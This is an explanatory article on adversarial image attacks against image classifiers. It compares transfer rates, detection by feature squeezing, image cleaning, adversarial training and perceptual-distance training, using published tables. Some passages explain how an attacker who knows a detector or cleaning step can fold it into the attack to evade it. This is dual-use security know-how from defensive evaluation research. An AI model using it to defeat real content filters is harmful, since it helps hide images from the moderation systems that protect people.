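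## Checking other classifiers and defences

An adversarial image that looks right to viewers may still fool only one classifier. Someone hiding a photograph from an unknown filter needs it to fool classifiers they have never seen, even after software has compressed or cleaned the image. To measure this effect on other classifiers, called transfer, a tester makes images with one classifier, the surrogate, and counts how often these images change another classifier's prediction.

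### Transfer from ResNet-50

Shamsabadi and colleagues made images to fool ResNet-50, then tested them on ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same design, and AlexNet, a network from 2012. The table shows how often the label changed.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Repeated sign method | 12.7% | 3.7% |
| EdgeFool | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| FilterFool, log transformation | 16.8% | 17.5% |
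| FilterFool, nonlinear detail enhancement | 40.7% | 52.3% |

These figures must count changes from the label each classifier gave the unaltered photograph. AlexNet mislabels 48% of the unaltered photographs, so DeepFool's success rate could not be as low as 1.8% if every wrong label counted as a success.

Adversarial images transfer less often when the new label must belong to a different group of labels. EdgeFool produced such a label for 17% of pictures on ResNet-18 and 27% on AlexNet. FilterFool with nonlinear detail enhancement did so for 22% and 29%, respectively.

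### Subtracting the filter's share

An ordinary photo filter changes many labels without any attack, so only label changes above the plain filter's rate count as adversarial transfer. Shamsabadi and colleagues give exact plain-filter rates for ResNet-50, so the fairest check is to test images made for the other two networks on ResNet-50.

| Attack and filter | Plain filter | Images made for ResNet-18 | Images made for AlexNet |
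|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeFool, nonlinear detail enhancement | 29% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| FilterFool, nonlinear detail enhancement | 29% | 33.1% | 32.4% |
| FilterFool, log transformation | 6% | 14.6% | 15.4% |

EdgeFool's images changed slightly fewer labels than the plain filter did, so these figures show no adversarial transfer. FilterFool's rate exceeds the plain filter's by 3 to 4 percentage points with detail enhancement and by about 9 with the log transformation. The log version has the lowest transfer rate in the table but the largest excess over the plain filter.

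The same correction would remove much of EdgeFool's 36% on ResNet-18. If the plain filter also changed 29% of labels there, only 7 points would remain. The filter may well change more labels on ResNet-18 and AlexNet, since both are less accurate than ResNet-50 on the original photographs.

Subtracting averages is still a rough method. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, the plain filter changes 290 labels and the adversarial version changes 330, with 250 pictures in both groups. The adversarial version then changes 80 labels that the plain filter leaves alone, and the plain filter changes 40 that the adversarial version leaves alone. A tester should report both counts, because subtracting the totals gives only the net difference of 40.

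Shamsabadi and colleagues also found that transfer rises with the strength of the filter. One would expect this if the filter itself causes most of the transfer, so a tester should repeat the plain-filter check at every strength.

### Newer classifiers

The EdgeFool and FilterFool results date from 2019 to 2022 and cover only three convolutional networks, two of them closely related. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models, including four vision transformers. The tests used 1,000 photographs, a budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The attacks in the table don't take edges into account. With momentum, each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps. GRA is a stronger attack from 2023.

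| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sign method | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| The same with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% | 49.7% |

Images made for a convolutional network transfer less well to the transformers ViT and Swin than to other convolutional networks. High transfer to AlexNet is therefore weak evidence that the images will fool a current transformer. GRA still fooled Swin on 71% of photographs.

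Wang and colleagues count every answer that differs from the true label, including mistakes the classifier would make on the original photograph. Such mistakes probably make up most of the 40% in the last column, since momentum nearly doubles the rate on ViT but adds less than a point on the adversarially trained network. The repeated sign method's rate is higher on that network than on any of the others, but this doesn't necessarily mean the attack works better there. A tester can avoid this problem by using only photographs that every classifier in the test labels correctly before the attack.

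A test of an edge-preserving attack should include at least one transformer and compare three versions of each photograph: the adversarial image, one made by the same base attack without the edge rule, and one with random noise that matches the adversarial changes in size and location. If the attack imitates a filter, the third version should instead be the photograph with only the ordinary filter applied.

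### How feature squeezing detects an attack

Feature squeezing, a detection method from 2018, simplifies a picture and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. It may reduce the number of colour levels or apply a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle one in a small window. If $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and $s(x)$ is the simplified picture, the detector computes

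$$\|p(x)-p(s(x))\|_1$$

which lies between 0 and 2. A value above a threshold marks the picture as adversarial.

Suppose a classifier gives an original photograph probabilities of 0.95 for dog, 0.02 for wolf and 0.03 for everything else. After the image is simplified, the probabilities are 0.92, 0.03 and 0.05, so the absolute changes add up to 0.06. An adversarial version gets 0.45, 0.48 and 0.07 before simplification and 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 after it. These changes add up to 0.80, so a threshold of 0.3 would catch the adversarial version.

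In the EdgeFool paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of original photographs. The table gives the detection rates for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on Private-Places365, a set of photographs of private scenes.

| Simplification | EdgeFool, ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, ImageNet | EdgeFool, Places | Carlini–Wagner, Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 colour levels | 4% | 99% | 1% | 31% |
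| 128 colour levels | 3% | 88% | 2% | 19% |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 | 32% | 99% | 28% | 48% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 13% | 92% | 19% | 33% |

With fewer colour levels, the detector flagged EdgeFool's images less often than original photographs because EdgeFool's changes are large enough to survive rounding. With 16 levels, the values are 17 apart. A Carlini–Wagner change from 130 to 131 would disappear because both values round to 136, whereas an EdgeFool change from 130 to 150 would remain because the values round to 136 and 153. The median filter works better against EdgeFool because it smooths away some of the strengthened detail.

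The test's detection rate for Carlini–Wagner images was 99% here but only 31% on Places, so the higher figure doesn't hold for the attack in general. An attacker can raise $\kappa$ to push the image further past the boundary, so that a slight simplification no longer restores the right label. An attacker who knows about the detector can also add its score to the attack's loss. The figures in the table are for attacks that used neither method.

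The 5% false-alarm rate applies to unedited photographs. Many people sharpen their pictures before posting them, and a detector that reacts to strong detail could flag those too. A service that wants to catch EdgeFool images should set the detector's threshold using ordinary filtered pictures.

### Cleaning the picture

A service can also simplify every picture before classifying it, without trying to detect an attack. The table shows how often the attacks still changed ResNet-50's label in tests by Shamsabadi and colleagues. FilterFool used nonlinear detail enhancement. Lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

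| Cleaning | DeepFool | Repeated sign method | EdgeFool | FilterFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 colour levels | 37% | 53% | 56% | 67% |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 | 30% | 51% | 40% | 47% |
| Median filter, 5 by 5 | 41% | 46% | 49% | 52% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 36% | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 35% | 38% | 52% | 51% |

Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that attacks based on the picture's content survive cleaning better than attacks with a small norm. The results for strong JPEG compression, which discards fine patterns, support this, as EdgeFool stays 14 points ahead of the repeated sign method. But with the small median filter, EdgeFool is 11 points behind.

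Cleaning also changes labels by itself. DeepFool's rate rises from 30% to 41% with a larger median filter. The larger filter can hardly preserve more of such a tiny perturbation, so it must be damaging the photographs themselves. With only two levels per colour channel, more than 90% of labels change for every attack. A tester should therefore also clean the original photographs and, for EdgeFool or FilterFool, the photographs that were filtered but not attacked. Without that second check, it isn't clear how much of EdgeFool's 52% under JPEG comes from the filter.

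Zhang and colleagues put a bilateral filter in front of Inception v3. The smooth attack still succeeded on 68% of images, compared with 82% for Carlini–Wagner and 100% for L2 projected gradient descent. But the smooth perturbations were smaller, with an average L2 size of 2.9 compared with 4.8 and 5.1 for the other two attacks, so the lower success rate doesn't show that the filter is better at removing smooth changes.

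As with detection, an attacker who knows how a service cleans pictures can include the cleaning in the attack and compute gradients through it. Where rounding blocks the gradient, the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, as AdvDrop does. A defence tested only against attacks that don't account for it may be much weaker than its test results suggest.

### Training against one-step attacks

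Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the picture. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Inception v3 trained partly on images altered by a one-step attack. They attacked it directly, with full access to the model, and by transfer, using images made for the ordinary Inception v3.

| Attack | Direct: success | Direct: L2 size | Transfer: success | Transfer: L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
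| One-step sign method | 6% | 6.40 | 4% | 10.20 |
| L2 projected gradient descent | 100% | 3.89 | 12% | 10.26 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95% | 6.43 | 2% | 10.21 |
| Carlini–Wagner with smoothing | 75% | 6.22 | 1% | 4.63 |

The training reduced the success rate of the attack it used, the one-step sign method, from 97% of images to 6%. It also made other attacks harder. For example, L2 projected gradient descent needed an average change of 3.89 instead of 1.80, or about 1.9 levels per value instead of 0.9.

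The defence did not make the network robust, because projected gradient descent still found an error for every photograph, using smaller changes than the one-step attack did. A likely reason is that a one-step attack relies on the loss being nearly linear. The network can learn to make the loss curve sharply near each picture, so that the first gradient points in a poor direction, while wrong answers remain close by in other directions, where projected gradient descent can still find them.

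The transfer figures would mislead a tester even more. The smooth attack succeeds 75% of the time when it can use the trained network's own gradients, but only 1% of the time in the transfer test. A low transfer rate shows only that perturbations made for the old network rarely fool the new one. The smooth perturbations were also less than half as large as the others in the transfer test, though even the larger ones rarely succeeded.

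The direct results also weaken the claim that smoothing does not reduce an attack's success. On this network, smoothing cut the success of Carlini–Wagner from 95% to 75%, but on an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, it raised success from 93% to 99%. The effect of a content-aware rule on success therefore has to be measured again for each defended classifier.

Training on a repeated attack is a stronger defence. Shamsabadi and colleagues made adversarial images for an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on a version trained on images from the repeated sign method. The success rates of DeepFool and the variants of the sign method fell below 20%, while that of FilterFool with gamma correction stayed above 50%. This was also a transfer test, and gamma correction darkens the photographs so much that the darkening alone may confuse the retrained network.

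### Training against perceptual distances

Training against one kind of change often leaves a classifier open to others. A network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker shifts the colours or bends the picture slightly. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, therefore replaced the pixel norm with LPIPS. If $\phi(x)$ lists the rescaled network features that LPIPS compares, the training looks for classifier weights $\theta$ that minimise

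$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x',y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is hard to compute because the permitted region has a complicated shape. One of their attacks replaces the strict limit with a penalty and maximises

$$\max_{i\neq y}\big(Z(x')_i-Z(x')_y\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds a misclassified image within the limit, much as Carlini and Wagner search for $c$. Training uses a faster version of the attack.

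Laidlaw and colleagues tested the perceptually trained classifier on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks not used in its training: L2, L-infinity, JPEG-based, spatial and recolouring attacks. They counted a photograph as correctly classified only if the classifier withstood all five.

| Training | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| L-infinity projected gradient descent | 0.5% |
| L2 projected gradient descent | 12.3% |
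| Perceptual adversarial training | 32.5% |

Perceptual training more than doubled the accuracy of the next best method, but two thirds of the photographs were still vulnerable to at least one of the five attacks in the test. The penalty attack was stronger than those five, and cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier studied to 2.4%. None of the five hides its change in edges or texture, so a tester can't assume that perceptual training also helps against attacks that do.

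The approach also depends on how well LPIPS matches human sight. Laidlaw and colleagues found that it matched people's judgements well across seven kinds of perturbation. But *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) points out that adversarial perturbations can also fool LPIPS and DreamSim, a newer distance of the same kind. An attacker could then make a visible change that LPIPS scores as small, or an invisible one that it scores as large. Distances that resist such attacks now include R-LPIPS, which is itself adversarially trained, and others based on robust versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

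These distances give perceptual training a better starting point, but the method has not become the standard defence. The seven robust classifiers that Nafi and colleagues attacked in 2025 were all trained with variants of ordinary adversarial training. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes adversarial training among its five defences but does not list perceptual training separately.

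### Comparing attacks at equal success

Most comparisons give every attack the same budget, but the attacks can still differ greatly in visibility, as MM-PGD and GeoShield did. Equal budgets also favour weak attacks, which look cleaner partly because they achieve less.

Suppose a tester runs attacks A and B at four budgets and records transfer success and LPIPS.

| Budget | A: success | A: LPIPS | B: success | B: LPIPS |
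|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 6% | 0.005 | 20% | 0.010 |
| 4/255 | 11% | 0.020 | 40% | 0.030 |
| 8/255 | 19% | 0.060 | 70% | 0.100 |
| 16/255 | 32% | 0.160 | 95% | 0.290 |

A has the lower LPIPS in every row, so it looks like the less visible attack. But A needs the full 16/255 to reach 32% success. B reaches 32% between the first two rows, at a budget of about 3.2/255, where its LPIPS is

$$0.010+\frac{32-20}{40-20}\times(0.030-0.010)=0.022$$

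At equal success, B's score is about a seventh of A's, and the ranking reverses.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, found this reversal in real attacks on 1,000 photographs, with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. At 16/255, projected gradient descent had an LPIPS of 0.155 but succeeded only 32% of the time, while OPS, a strong transfer attack from 2025, had an LPIPS of 0.293 and succeeded 96% of the time. At the same 32% success rate, the stronger transfer attacks needed much smaller budgets and had better scores than projected gradient descent.

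The budgets needed for about 50% success differ just as much. The sign method with momentum needed 22/255, while MDCSMEF, which averages gradients at points around the current image and shrinks its steps as it goes, needed 6/255.

The reported success rates are averages over eight classifiers, including four transformers and the surrogate, ResNet-50. If projected gradient descent fools ResNet-50 almost every time, its average success rate of 32% implies a rate of only about 22% on the other seven. A tester should match the attacks' success rates on the classifiers that matter, excluding the surrogate.

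For attacks that search for the smallest change on each picture instead of using a fixed budget, Zhang and colleagues plot the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds with a change of at most $D$. The average change can mislead here too. Suppose one attack needs changes of 1.0, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.2 on the first four of five pictures, an average of 1.6, and fails on the fifth. Another succeeds on all five with changes of 0.8, 1.0, 1.6, 2.0 and 6.0, an average of 2.3. The second attack needs a smaller change on each of the first four pictures, and its average is higher only because it also succeeds on the fifth.

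### A penalty on the largest change

Dai and colleagues also propose an addition to existing transfer attacks. These attacks tend to push a large share of the pixel values right up to the budget, which causes coloured specks and ringing along edges. The addition keeps the budget and penalises the largest change as well:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -L(x+\delta,y)+\lambda\|\delta\|_\infty$$

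An ordinary gradient step on this penalty would affect only the values tied for the largest change. Dai and colleagues instead use the identity

$$\lambda\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_{\|v\|_1\le\lambda}\ \sum_i v_i\delta_i$$

and update two sets of numbers in turn. The perturbation follows the base attack's direction $u$ minus the correction $v$, and then returns to the permitted region. The correction grows where the perturbation is large, subject to a limit of $\lambda$ on the sum of its absolute values:

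$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t+\alpha(u_t-v_t)\big),\qquad v_{t+1}=\Pi_\lambda\big(v_t+\beta(2\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes, and each $\Pi$ maps its input back into the permitted set. The addition does not change how the base attack computes its direction, so it works with many attacks and needs no edge map or extra network.

At 16/255, the addition lowered LPIPS by 17% on average across seven attacks. The success rate rose slightly for six of them and fell by 0.4 percentage points for OPS. The sign method with momentum improved most: its LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198, and its success rate rose from 42.9% to 44.2%.

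Even with the penalty, the largest change to a pixel value usually equalled the budget. Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer values reach this limit, and their PSNR figures fit this. For the sign method with momentum, the figures correspond to a typical change of about 11.5 levels without the penalty and 8.6 with it. The version with the penalty also had better scores at equal success, so the penalty's effect differs from that of lowering the budget.

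The gains may be somewhat smaller on new photographs, because Dai and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each attack using the same 1,000 pictures on which they report results. They acknowledge that image scores can't replace a study with viewers.

In another of their comparisons, the surrogate was a vision transformer and success was about 63%. PS Attack, a content-aware attack that uses a map of just-noticeable differences, had an LPIPS of 0.320. OPS with the penalty had 0.042 without such a map. The comparison shows that a good map can't make up for a weak base attack, so testers should judge an edge map on a strong one. It doesn't show that visibility maps are useless, because the two attacks also differ in how well they transfer.

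### Combining attacks with DASH

DASH, introduced by Nafi and colleagues in 2025, combines existing attacks. At each stage, ten attacks each alter the same picture, and DASH passes a weighted average of the results to the next stage. Averaging keeps changes large where the attacks shift a value in the same direction and partly cancels them where the directions differ. For example, if three attacks change a value by 7, 7 and −7 levels, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average change is 4.2 levels.

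DASH learns the weights by minimising

$$1.3\,p_y(x')+\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')\big)$$

where $p_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label. It learns one set of weights for many pictures, and weights learned on one classifier also worked on others.

We can use the results on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to compare attacks at equal success rates. The last column shows the average success rate after four kinds of image cleaning, including JPEG compression.

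| Attack | Direct success | SSIM | LPIPS | Success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.8% | 0.954 | 0.021 | 73.5% |
| DASH | 99.8% | 0.932 | 0.016 | 99.6% |

DASH is not clearly better than Carlini–Wagner when the classifier is attacked directly. It has the better LPIPS but the worse SSIM, even though its loss includes SSIM. Its advantage is that it still works after a defence cleans the image. Nafi and colleagues explain that Carlini–Wagner stops pushing once the label is wrong, while DASH keeps lowering the probability of the correct label. A larger $\kappa$ would make Carlini–Wagner push further too, so a tester should try that before crediting the advantage to DASH's mixing.

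Transfer was less consistent. On CIFAR-100, images made for one robust classifier fooled two others 85% of the time on average, compared with 75% for DiffAttack. Images made for a different robust classifier transferred 63% of the time, slightly less than AdvAD's 65%, though with a much better SSIM (0.95 against 0.84).

On one CIFAR-100 classifier, going from one stage to two raised average success, with and without cleaning, from 52% to 99%. Nafi and colleagues attribute this to the second stage helping the attack escape poor solutions, but LPIPS also rose from 0.003 to 0.012. Several of the base attacks have a limit of 7/255, and a second stage could add another 7/255 if the software measures the change from the mixed picture instead of the original. A tester would have to give the one-stage version a higher limit and compare both versions at equal success to tell whether the gain came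 from a better search or a larger change.
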